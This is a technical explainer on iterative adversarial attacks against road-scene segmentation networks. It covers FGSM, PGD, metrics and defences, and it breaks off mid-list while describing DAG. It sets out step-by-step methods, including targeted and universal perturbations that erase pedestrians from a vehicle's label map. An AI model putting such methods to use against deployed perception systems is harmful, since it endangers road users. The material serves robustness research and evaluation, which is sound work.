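# Iterative adversarial attacks on road-scene segmentation networks, and the defences against them

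## What does a road-scene segmentation network do, and what counts as attacking it?

Semantic segmentation is the task of assigning a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Neural networks that do this could interpret camera images in automated vehicles. Like most image-recognition networks, they can fail when someone makes small, deliberately computed changes to the input. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds it is an adversarial attack. The most damaging attacks are iterative. They change the image in many small steps and compute each step from the network's gradients. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran a hundred such steps against PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, on street scenes. The network's score on the usual 0-to-100 scale of segmentation quality fell from 73.98 to 0.27, although no colour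 value changed by more than about 3% of its range.

### From camera image to label map

An automated vehicle usually carries radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras, and combines their data before it plans a manoeuvre. Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, attribute the interest in cameras to their lower cost and data volume compared with lidar. They also show that segmentation need not be slow, running the lightweight network ICNet at 19 to 26 images a second on 2048 × 1024 pixel images, depending on the graphics card.

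Many of these networks descend from the design in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016), which adapts classifiers, networks that assign one class to a whole image. A classifier's last layers discard all information about position and return a single score per class. The paper points out that these layers are equivalent to convolutions, filters that slide across an image, and that a network rewritten this way accepts an image of any size and returns a grid of scores. AlexNet, an early deep classifier, scores one image of 227 × 227 pixels; its rewritten form turns an image of 500 × 500 pixels into a 10 × 10 grid. That grid is far too coarse to outline a cyclist, so the network enlarges it to the size of the image and mixes in finer detail from earlier layers. Each output still depends on a whole patch of the input around it, called the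 receptive field, so a change to one part of the image can alter the label of a pixel some distance away.

For every pixel, the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If a pixel's logits for road, car and pedestrian are 2.0, 0.7 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.703, 0.192 and 0.105. The network labels the pixel road because that class has the highest probability. The labels of all pixels together form the label map.

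Cityscapes is the standard test bed for road scenes. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) built it for research on self-driving cars and describe it in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They recorded street scenes in 50 cities, most of them German, with a stereo camera behind the windshield, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined everything visible in 5,000 of the images, which took more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control. They distinguished 30 classes. The benchmark scores 19 of these and ignores pixels that the annotators marked as void because the content was unclear.

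The 5,000 images divide into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The organisers withhold the test labels. Attack experiments need true labels to measure the damage, so they typically run on the 500 validation images.

### Loss, gradient and budget

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Segmentation networks are usually trained with per-pixel cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, averaged over all pixels. The pixel in the example has a loss of −ln 0.703, or 0.35, if it really is road, and −ln 0.105, or 2.25, if it is a pedestrian.

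An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises when each colour value of each pixel increases slightly. The computation starts at the logits, where the derivative of cross-entropy is the predicted probability, with one subtracted for the true class. If the true class is road, the derivatives are −0.297 for road, 0.192 for car and 0.105 for pedestrian. Lowering the road logit and raising the other two therefore increases the loss, and applying the chain rule layer by layer gives the direction in which to change each colour value. The gradient for the whole image is the sum of the contributions from every pixel's loss, and these contributions can conflict.

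Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, write the attack as an optimisation problem. With x for the image, y for the true label map, f for the network and δ for the perturbation, the attacker looks for

maximum over δ of the sum over all pixels of Loss(f(x + δ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε for every colour value,

where x + δ must also remain a valid image. The limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Ordinary images store colour values from 0 to 255, so papers mostly write the budget as a fraction of 255. Gu and colleagues allow 8/255, and *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) keeps to the same figure. The budget restricts each value separately and puts no limit on how many values change: a Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million of them, and an attack may shift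 every one by the full amount. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the budget in a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and returns to the budget after each.

Some work instead fixes the damage in advance and searches for the smallest perturbation that causes it, as Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) do in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) considers both how low accuracy can go within a given budget and how small a budget brings accuracy below a given level. An answer to one question can't be converted into an answer to the other, so two papers that seem to report different degrees of robustness for similar networks may have measured different quantities.

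### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing a gradient requires access to the network itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. It acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption and justifies it as a way to test systems against the worst case. In segmentation research, the term usually means only that the attack uses the target network's own gradients.

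An attacker without those gradients can try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a different network, the surrogate, and hoping it also works on the target. For example, Gu and colleagues attacked PSPNet and then fed the altered images to DeepLabV3, a second segmentation network. They call this a black-box test, which in NIST's terms means that the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system. But they had trained both networks on the same dataset, and an attacker with access to such data better fits NIST's intermediate category, gray-box.

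Adversarial training is a defence that trains a network on attacked images so that it learns to label them correctly. A regulariser is a term added to the training loss to encourage a desired property, such as smoothness. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients have become useless to an attacker but harmful perturbations still exist, so the network passes a white-box test without being safe.

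Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true labels to make the network give any wrong label to as many pixels as possible. True labels are not available on the road, but Bär and colleagues note that the network's own output on the clean image can stand in for them. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for a particular label map that the attacker wants the network to output.

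Rony and colleagues observe that untargeted attacks can produce label maps so unnatural that a simple filter could reject them. For Cityscapes, they therefore also use a plausible target, the most common label at each position across the training images, smoothed to look like a street. Bär and colleagues aim to hide a chosen class. Using a method from Metzen and colleagues, they set a target in which each pixel of that class takes the nearest label of another class, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. In their example images, the pedestrians or the cars disappear from the label map and the rest of the street is unchanged.

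### Scoring the damage

How bad such an attack is depends heavily on the measure, as a small example shows. An image might have 100 pixels, of which 80 show road, 16 a car and 4 a pedestrian. Before the attack, the network labels every pixel correctly except two car pixels, which it labels as road.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label, here 98%. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average of TP / (TP + FP + FN) over all classes. For each class, TP counts the pixels correctly given that class, FP counts pixels wrongly given it, and FN counts pixels of the class that received another label. Road has 80 true positives and 2 false positives, so its IoU is 80/82, or 97.6%. The IoU is 14/16, or 87.5%, for the car and 4/4, or 100%, for the pedestrian. The mIoU is therefore 95.0%.

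Now suppose an attack makes the network label the four pedestrian pixels as road and changes no others. Pixel accuracy falls to 94%. The pedestrian's IoU drops to zero, road's IoU falls slightly because of the new false positives, and mIoU falls to 60.2%. For comparison, the last row of the table shows an attack that also causes four pixels to be mislabelled, but turns road into car.

| | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Car IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU | Share of wrong pixels |
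|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 98% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 100% | 95.0% | 2% |
| Pedestrian becomes road | 94% | 93.0% | 87.5% | 0% | 60.2% | 6% |
| Four road pixels become car | 94% | 92.7% | 70.0% | 100% | 87.6% | 6% |

Rony and colleagues define the pixel success rate as the share of scored pixels that meet the attacker's condition. The rate means very little without its denominator. If the condition is "any wrong label", the erased pedestrian yields 6%, including 2% from before the attack, because the formula also counts the network's own mistakes. If the attacker wanted only the four pedestrian pixels to become road, the rate is 100% of those four pixels. If the goal was a complete label map, equal to the network's original output except for the pedestrian, the rate is again 100%, but 96% of the pixels met the condition before the attack.

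The example exaggerates how sharply mIoU changes because it has only three classes. Cityscapes averages over 19, so losing one class entirely can lower mIoU by at most 5.3 points through that class's own IoU. In the experiment by Bär and colleagues, the erasing attack lowered mIoU on the validation set from 67.3% to 57.6%, a score that a mediocre but working network could also get. Another of their perturbations scrambled the whole scene and lowered mIoU to 4.6%. The second attack is far worse by mIoU, but the first may be more dangerous for a vehicle because a clean-looking street with no people in it gives no sign that anything is wrong.

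As a baseline for low scores, Cordts and colleagues tested a fixed prediction that ignores the image and gives each pixel position its most frequent training label. It reached roughly 10% mIoU, so a network that scores well below that does worse than guessing without the image.

Cordts and colleagues warn that IoU favours objects that cover a large area, whereas Rony and colleagues find mIoU biased towards small regions. Both are right, because they describe different steps of the calculation. Published IoU figures are computed from pixel counts summed over the entire test set, so one nearby car affects the IoU for "car" more than a dozen distant ones. mIoU then averages the classes with equal weight, so a rare class counts for as much as the road.

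The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Croce and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, with a budget of 12/255. Their attack on pixel accuracy left 31.5% of pixels correct and an mIoU of 10.3%. A variant that gives more weight to rare classes left more pixels correct (36.9%) but lowered mIoU to 6.7%. The variant relies on the fact that mIoU can never exceed the average of the per-class accuracies, because IoU also counts false positives in its denominator. Unlike mIoU, that average splits into contributions from each image, so an attacker can work on one image at a time.

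None of this arises for classifiers, because their single label is either right or wrong. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, therefore lists a success rate for classifiers but falls in IoU, mIoU or pixel accuracy for segmentation networks. Segmentation papers that do refer to success define it in different ways. Rony and colleagues count an attack on an image as successful once 99% of the scored pixels meet the condition, and admit that the threshold is arbitrary. *SegTrans* (2025), a paper on transfer attacks, calculates its "attack success rate" from mIoU before and after the attack. Erasing the pedestrian fails the 99% rule for untargeted attacks but counts as a 37% success when measured by the relative fall in mIoU.

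## Why can a barely visible change relabel a whole street scene?

A budget of 8/255 limits how far each colour value can move, but an image has millions of values and the network adds up their effects. An attacker who moves every value slightly in the right direction can therefore shift a pixel's scores enough to change its label. To relabel a whole scene, a single perturbation has to do this for many pixels at once, and how well it does so depends on the network's structure.

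### How small changes add up

For a small perturbation δ, a straight-line approximation predicts any score s that the network computes:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + sum over all colour values i of gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the derivative of s with respect to value i. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the score rises most when δᵢ is +ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|gᵢ|, so the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, derive the single step of FGSM from the same approximation.

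A full-size Cityscapes image, at 2048 × 1024 pixels, has 6,291,456 colour values. The road pixel from the previous section has a logit of 2.0 for road and 0.7 for car, a gap of 1.3. Suppose, for illustration, that the derivatives of this gap with respect to the colour values have a mean absolute size of 0.00001, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. Their absolute values then sum to 62.9, so a budget of 8/255 can shift the gap by 1.97. This is more than enough for the car score to overtake the road score, which takes a budget of only about 5.3/255.

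Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing. If all the derivatives were equal in size and each value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects would cancel and the gap would typically shift by about 0.0008. The attacker's shift is about 2,500 times larger, only because the attacker chooses the sign of each change.

Larger images help the attacker, though by less than the number of values suggests. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explain why with a single neuron connected to d inputs. Its weights normally start with a variance of 1/d, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about 1/√d in size, so the absolute values of all d weights add up to roughly √d. They proved that the same √d growth holds for many networks before training,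 including convolutional ones.

The rule also held after training, in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged from 32 × 32 pixels to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels. The sum of absolute derivatives still grew with √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on clean images did not depend on size. Doubling the width and height of an image therefore roughly doubles the shift an attacker can cause. Adversarial training weakened this dependence and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

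These experiments tested classifiers with budgets of at most 0.5% of the colour range, whereas 8/255 is 3.1%. Over the larger distance, the gradient can change, making a linear approximation less accurate. Iterative attacks reduce this error by recomputing the gradient after every small step.

### One perturbation for two million labels

A full-size label map has 2,097,152 pixels, and a change that raises the car score at one of them may lower it at another. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, calculated how much this conflict could weaken the attack. They treated each output pixel as a separate task and measured vulnerability by the length of the gradient of the average loss. If the pixels' gradients are independent, with zero mean and equal variance, they partly cancel, and the length falls in proportion to 1/√M for M pixels. For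 a full label map, the gradient would be about 0.07% as long as for a single pixel.

Real pixels are not independent, and the general form of the theorem allows for correlation. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, it simplifies to

vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M).

When ρ = 0.1, averaging over a hundred pixels leaves a gradient 33% as large as a single pixel's, and averaging over two million leaves one 32% as large. Even a slight correlation between the pixels' gradients keeps the average from vanishing.

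Mao and colleagues checked the trend on a dilated residual network (DRN) trained on Cityscapes, using random subsets of its output pixels. As the subsets grew, the gradient shrank and accuracy under FGSM and PGD rose. The gain was fastest for small subsets, whose pixels tend to lie far apart, and slowed as the subsets included more neighbouring pixels. They take this as a formal explanation of why segmentation is "inherently robust" compared with classification.

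The gradient did shrink in their test, but many labels can still change when the gradient of the average loss is small. The theorem also assumes that the gradients average zero because training has converged, but convergence concerns the gradient with respect to the weights, not the image. In the same paper, a hundred steps of PGD with a budget of only 4/255 reduced a smaller DRN's mIoU from 48.6% to 10.2%. The lower score is about the same as that of the fixed prediction by Cordts and colleagues, which ignores the image.

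Conflict between pixels probably protects so little because the pixels share most of the network. The early layers compute one set of features, such as edges and textures, and every label depends on them. The labels of two road pixels depend on much the same features, so a change that pushes one away from "road" tends to push the other away too.

### How context carries a change across the image

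The first fully convolutional networks had fairly small receptive fields, so a change could affect only the labels near it. Later designs widened them because context improves accuracy. For example, a grey surface is easier to recognise as road if there are cars on it.

Segmentation networks add context in several ways. Dilated convolutions leave gaps between the points that a filter samples, so the same number of weights covers a larger area. PSPNet uses pyramid pooling, which averages features over regions of several sizes and feeds the averages back into the prediction at every position. PSANet and DANet use attention, which gives each position a weighted combination of features from all the others. With pooling or attention across the whole image, a change in one corner can affect every label.

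In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) tested whether an attacker can exploit this without altering the target. They selected 150 Cityscapes validation images in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area. Their attack could alter only pixels of static classes, such as road and buildings, and tried to give the pixels of moving objects the label of the nearest background while preserving all other labels. The gradients for preserving labels could outweigh those for changing them, so the attack ignored pixels that already had the desired label with a confidence of at least 0.3. The untargeted parts of the scene kept their labels more than 98% of the time.

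In the next test, the attack could not change the image within a certain distance of any moving object. The table gives the share of moving-object pixels that took the label the attacker wanted. The attack ran for at most 100 steps and stopped once this share reached 90%, so 90% is a ceiling set by the stopping rule.

| Network | Clean mIoU | No minimum distance | 50 pixels away | 100 pixels away | 150 pixels away |
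|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66% | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN (dilated convolutions) | 64% | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet (attention) | 67% | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet (pyramid pooling) | 73% | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet (attention) | 72% | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

All of these networks except DRN share the same backbone, the part that computes the features, so the contrast with the plain fully convolutional network (FCN) suggests that the context modules make the others easier to fool. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks. But context fits the results better than accuracy does, since DRN was slightly less accurate than FCN and still easier to fool. The comparison fixes the step size instead of the budget, but this does not seem to favour FCN. In a related experiment that changed all static areas, the largest change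 to any value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07 for FCN and 0.02 for PSANet.

The attacker does not need to perturb the whole background either. Nakka and Salzmann divided it into patches, added a penalty that drives the perturbation in most patches to zero, and perturbed only the most effective patches. When they left 95% of the static area untouched, the attack still relabelled 44% of the moving-object pixels for PSANet and 21% for PSPNet, but 1% for FCN.

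They also computed a single patch from 100 images and placed it at the centre of 400 others. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of the labels for PSANet but only 11% for PSPNet. For PSPNet, a patch covering 9% of the image changed 83%. These patches are more than barely visible because they alter colour values by up to 30% of the full range.

Transformer networks use attention throughout, so by the same reasoning distant changes should affect them too. This experiment did not test that, because its five networks are all convolutional, though some have attention added near the end.

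### What the first broad comparison of networks got right and wrong

An attacker who can alter the whole image needs context less. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) studied this setting in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, which they describe as the first rigorous evaluation of attacks on modern segmentation networks. PSPNet looked comparatively strong in their tests, which covered eight architectures on 346 images from PASCAL VOC and the 500 Cityscapes validation images, reduced to 1024 × 512 pixels. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25/255 to 32/255.

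Their iterative attack moved each value by 1/255 per step and took few steps, five for a budget of 4/255 and ten for 8/255. The untargeted version gave these mIoU scores on Cityscapes:

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENet | 53.4% | 22.6% | 9.3% | 5.7% |
| ICNet | 56.5% | 30.9% | 13.6% | 7.6% |
| FCN8 | 62.1% | 31.1% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| DilatedNet without context module | 59.0% | 30.6% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
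| DilatedNet with context module | 62.3% | 31.4% | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| PSPNet | 74.4% | 40.2% | 16.4% | 8.9% |

Network size offered little protection. DilatedNet's parameters take up 512.6 MB and ENet's 1.5 MB, yet the two networks performed similarly under attack. Residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, seemed to help more. On PASCAL VOC with an attack budget of 8/255, FCN8 kept an IoU of 14.2% with a residual backbone and 10.0% with a non-residual one.

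Arnab and colleagues also report that DilatedNet is typically more robust without its context module, which would be consistent with the results of the indirect attacks. But the evidence is thin. The gap on Cityscapes is a fraction of a point, and on PASCAL VOC the same attack at 4/255 reversed the order, leaving 16.7% with the module and 13.4% without it.

Even an attack with a budget of 0.25/255 cut PSPNet's score on Cityscapes from 74.4% to 58.5%. This shows how sensitive the network is, but ordinary image files store colours as whole numbers, which usually removes a perturbation this small.

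Stronger attacks have since undermined the idea that some of these standard networks are inherently robust. The hundred-step attack by Gu and colleagues reduced PSPNet's score to 0.27% at a budget of 8/255, where Arnab and colleagues had measured 8.9%. The image sizes differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but 0.27% is lower than every score in the earlier Cityscapes results, including those at 32/255. The new result also casts doubt on Arnab and colleagues' finding that a single step can do more damage than an iterative attack on Cityscapes when the budget is large. They suspected that a property of the dataset was responsible, but a simpler explanation is that their iterative attack used too few iterations.

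They preferred DeepLab v2 for safety-critical use. It processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. They reasoned that a perturbation computed at one scale loses its effect at another, and the measurements support this. On PASCAL VOC at 8/255, a targeted iterative attack computed at half size did not lower the full-size version's score.

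An attacker who knows about the three scales can include them all in the gradient. The same attack then left the multiscale network with 21.5% of its clean IoU, compared with 15.5% for the full-size version alone. When the network averaged the three predictions instead of keeping the most confident, the figure was 16.7%, so the advantage almost disappeared. The averaging version had looked much better under an untargeted attack, at 37.7% against 18.6%. But a network's robustness should be judged by its result under the most damaging attack, and the untargeted attack was the weaker one here.

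The study's most durable result concerns conditional random fields (CRFs), which revise the label map so that pixels close together or similar in colour tend to share a label. CRF-RNN, which adds a CRF to FCN8, was markedly more robust to untargeted attacks than FCN8 alone. Arnab and colleagues found that increasing the smoothing did not improve robustness, although smoothing had seemed the obvious explanation for the gain because adversarial perturbations look like fine-grained noise.

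Robustness did track confidence. CRF-RNN gave its chosen labels an average probability of 99.1%, and FCN8 gave its own 95.2%. At these averages, the derivative of the loss for a correctly labelled pixel's true class is −0.009 for CRF-RNN and −0.048 for FCN8. The contributions do not shrink equally across pixels, so the few uncertain or already wrong pixels probably come to dominate the summed gradient. This matters because FGSM uses only the sign of that gradient, which would stay the same if every pixel's contribution shrank equally.

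This is gradient masking, and Arnab and colleagues got around it in two ways. First, they computed the perturbation on FCN8, without the CRF, and applied it to CRF-RNN. This did more damage than a perturbation computed from CRF-RNN's own gradients. Second, they ran a targeted attack towards the class the network considered least likely. That class has a probability near zero, so its derivative is close to −1 and the gradient is large again. Under this attack, CRF-RNN was barely more robust than FCN8. DeepLab v2 behaved the same way when they added a CRF to it.

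## How is an iterative attack on a segmentation network built?

If the loss rose in a straight line, as the approximation in the previous section assumes, the most damaging perturbation would move every colour value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

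attacked image = x + ε · sign(gradient of Loss(f(x), y) with respect to x),

where sign is +1 for a positive derivative and −1 for a negative one. The attack needs only one gradient. For logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights and two classes, it is exact, and no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. In their test, such a model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM raised this to 99% with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range.

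Deep networks are only approximately linear, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, warns against relying on FGSM alone. FGSM's inventors wanted to show how linear neural networks are and never meant it as a strong attack.

### From one step to many

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied FGSM repeatedly in smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the procedure as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and started it from random points inside the budget. Apart from the random start, the two attacks are nearly identical.

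Gu and colleagues write PGD for a segmentation network as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to every colour value.
2. Run the network on the result and average the cross-entropy over all pixels.
3. Compute the gradient of this average, and move every colour value by the step size α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the image back into the budget: a value more than ε away from the original moves back to exactly ε away.
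5. Clip the image to valid colours, from 0 to 255.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

With N pixels and xₜ for the image after t steps, this amounts to

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gradient of (1/N) · sum over pixels i of CE(f(xₜ)ᵢ, yᵢ))),

where CE is the cross-entropy and clip covers both the budget and the valid range. Averaging over the pixels instead of summing makes no difference to the attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. Each step takes one pass forwards through the network and one backwards, so a hundred-step attack costs about a hundred times as much as FGSM.

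### Two steps by hand

A toy network with two input values and two output pixels, A and B, is small enough to follow by hand. Both pixels show road, and the only other class is car. The input values are 100 and 250, and the attack changes them by d₁ and d₂. The gap between the road logit and the car logit is

gap A = 0.5 − 0.10 d₁ − 0.05 d₂,

gap B = 3.0 − 0.40 d₁ + 0.20 d₂.

A pixel turns into car when its gap falls below zero. Raising the first value works against both pixels, whereas raising the second works against A but makes B safer. With two classes, the derivative of a pixel's cross-entropy with respect to its gap is −p, where p is the probability that the network gives to car. The derivatives of the mean loss are therefore

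first value: (0.10 p_A + 0.40 p_B) / 2,

second value: (0.05 p_A − 0.20 p_B) / 2.

Suppose the budget is 8, the step size is 6, and the random start adds 2 to the first value and 1 to the second, giving 102 and 251. Here p_A is 0.438 and p_B is 0.083, so the derivatives are 0.0385 and 0.0026. Both are positive, so both values rise by 6, to 108 and 257. The first is at the limit of the budget. The second is within the budget but is not a valid colour value, so the attack clips it to 255.

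Now p_A is 0.634 and p_B is 0.310. The derivatives are 0.094 and −0.015, so the first value rises by 6 again, to 114, and the second falls by 6, to 249. Projection returns the first to 108, and the network now labels both pixels as car.

| | Input values | Gap A | Gap B | Mean loss | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 100, 250 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.26 | none |
| Random start | 102, 251 | 0.25 | 2.40 | 0.33 | none |
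| After step 1 | 108, 255 | −0.55 | 0.80 | 0.69 | A |
| After step 2 | 108, 249 | −0.25 | −0.40 | 0.87 | A and B |

FGSM from the clean image ends at 108 and 255, where only A is wrong. PGD passes through the same point but then corrects its direction. The gaps in this example are linear, so the correction comes entirely from the softmax, which gave B more influence on the gradient once B's prediction was less certain.

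A third step would lower the second value to 243 and raise the mean loss to 1.23, but A would be classified as road again. PGD maximises the loss as a proxy for the number of wrong pixels. Newer attacks reweight the loss because a higher loss does not always mean more wrong pixels.

### Step size, number of steps and starting point

The step size has to suit the number of steps, because a pixel value that starts at one edge of the budget must move 2ε to reach the other. Gu and colleagues use steps of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.55/255, so ten steps can cover 25.5/255, well over the 16/255 between the two edges.

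Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1/255 and, for a budget of ε/255, set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives ten steps for a budget of 8/255, only two more than are needed to reach the edge from the clean image. If a value's gradient points the other way in two of the ten steps, the value ends up only 6/255 from where it started. Arnab and colleagues set their step counts by the same rule, which may partly explain why their attack did less damage to PSPNet than that of Gu and colleagues, who took ten longer steps.

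The iterative attack's short steps may also partly explain why a single-step attack beat it on Cityscapes at large perturbation budgets, although Arnab and colleagues did not see this effect on PASCAL VOC. By the standards of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, when an iterative attack does worse than a single-step one, there is reason to check the iterative attack before drawing conclusions about the network.

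Steps that are too long make the pixel values jump back and forth across the best point without settling. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a thousand steps of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, against adversarially trained classifiers. The loss tended to level off below the best achievable value at every fixed step size they tried, from 2ε down to ε/100.

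Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. When all the attacks maximised cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 classifiers. The average gain was small, with classifiers keeping 54.00% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest fixed setting. An adaptive step is useful mainly because nobody knows the right fixed step for a new network in advance. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, also found iterative sign attacks highly sensitive to the step size and got better results on two small image datasets by drawing it at random.

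An attack with too few steps makes a network look more robust than it is. The checklist recommends doubling the number of steps and confirming that the success rate does not rise. For classifiers, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a few steps. Gu and colleagues argue that segmentation needs more, because the attack has to change many labels and pixels that are already misclassified soon dominate the gradient. A flat loss curve does not prove that the attack has found the worst case. Croce and Hein saw plateaus that a better step size would have overcome, and they call it misleading to judge an attack by its number of steps.

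The starting point matters most when the gradient at the clean image is uninformative, a form of gradient masking that weak adversarial training can cause. A random start moves the attack away from the clean image, and an attacker can also repeat the attack from several starts and keep the best result.

How much such restarts add is less clear. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find much better solutions than PGD does. However, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that an adversarially trained classifier kept 57.2% accuracy after a hundred steps from one start, but only 52.9%, on a subset of 1,000 test images, when an external tester added 1,000 restarts.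 In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on all four datasets.

These findings are compatible because a classifier counts as fooled if any one run succeeds, so a slightly higher loss can change the outcome for an image near the decision boundary. Restarts may change a segmentation score less, since it averages over many pixels, but all of this evidence comes from image-level models.

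### Steering the network towards a chosen label map

A targeted attack replaces the true labels with the labels that the attacker wants and reverses the sign of the step:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(gradient of Loss(f(xₜ), y_target))).

Kurakin and colleagues attacked a classifier by targeting the class to which it gave the lowest probability. For a segmentation network, the target is a complete label map, so the attacker also has to choose labels for the rest of the scene.

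Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, wanted to hide pedestrians without changing the rest of the segmentation. They built the target map by replacing each predicted pedestrian label with the nearest non-pedestrian label, a method Bär and colleagues later adopted. Metzen and colleagues also computed a single perturbation that works on many images. At each step, they averaged the gradient over 1,700 Cityscapes training images containing pedestrians and used the sign of that average to update the perturbation. An attacker can compute such a perturbation in advance and add it to new images without further access to the network.

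The target network was FCN-8s, an early fully convolutional design, on images reduced to 1024 × 512 pixels. The attack started from a zero perturbation and took 60 steps of 1/255, keeping the perturbation within 10/255. To avoid fitting the training images too closely, it computed a tile of 512 × 512 pixels and repeated it across the image. It ignored pixels that already had their target label with confidence above 0.75, much as Nakka and Salzmann later did.

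With equal weights, the attack mostly preserved the background, because pedestrians cover few pixels. Metzen and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss by ω for pedestrian pixels and by 1 − ω for all others. The table gives the results on validation images the attack had not used. Hidden pixels are pixels the network labelled as pedestrian before the attack but not after, and preserved pixels are non-pedestrian pixels that kept their predicted label.

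| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

At the highest weight, one pedestrian pixel counts for as much as 9,999 others. The network then misses almost all pedestrians, but about one in seven of the remaining pixels also changes label. Metzen and colleagues concede that the label map looks patchy and would probably raise suspicion on closer inspection. Perturbations computed for a single image hid the pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly, so the damage to the background comes mostly from using one perturbation for every image.

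The shared perturbation hid 34% of pedestrian pixels at a budget of 2/255 and 81% at 5/255, but doubling the budget from 10/255 to 20/255 added only one percentage point. On the training images, a budget of 10/255 was enough to hide all pedestrian pixels, so the remaining failures arise because the perturbation does not transfer fully to unseen images.

In another experiment, Metzen and colleagues chose the label map of one arbitrary street and computed a single perturbation to make the network output that map for any image. With a perturbation size of 10/255, the network gave 91% of pixels in the validation images the label from that map. Both attacks assume that the attacker can alter the digital image precisely, and they did not test either attack in front of a camera.

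### Attacking only the pixels that are still correct

PGD keeps pushing on pixels that it has already fooled. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, avoided this with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It first gives every class a random wrong class as its target, so that in one image all dog pixels might have to become train. Each step then has four parts:

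1. Find the active set, which consists of all pixels that the network still labels correctly.
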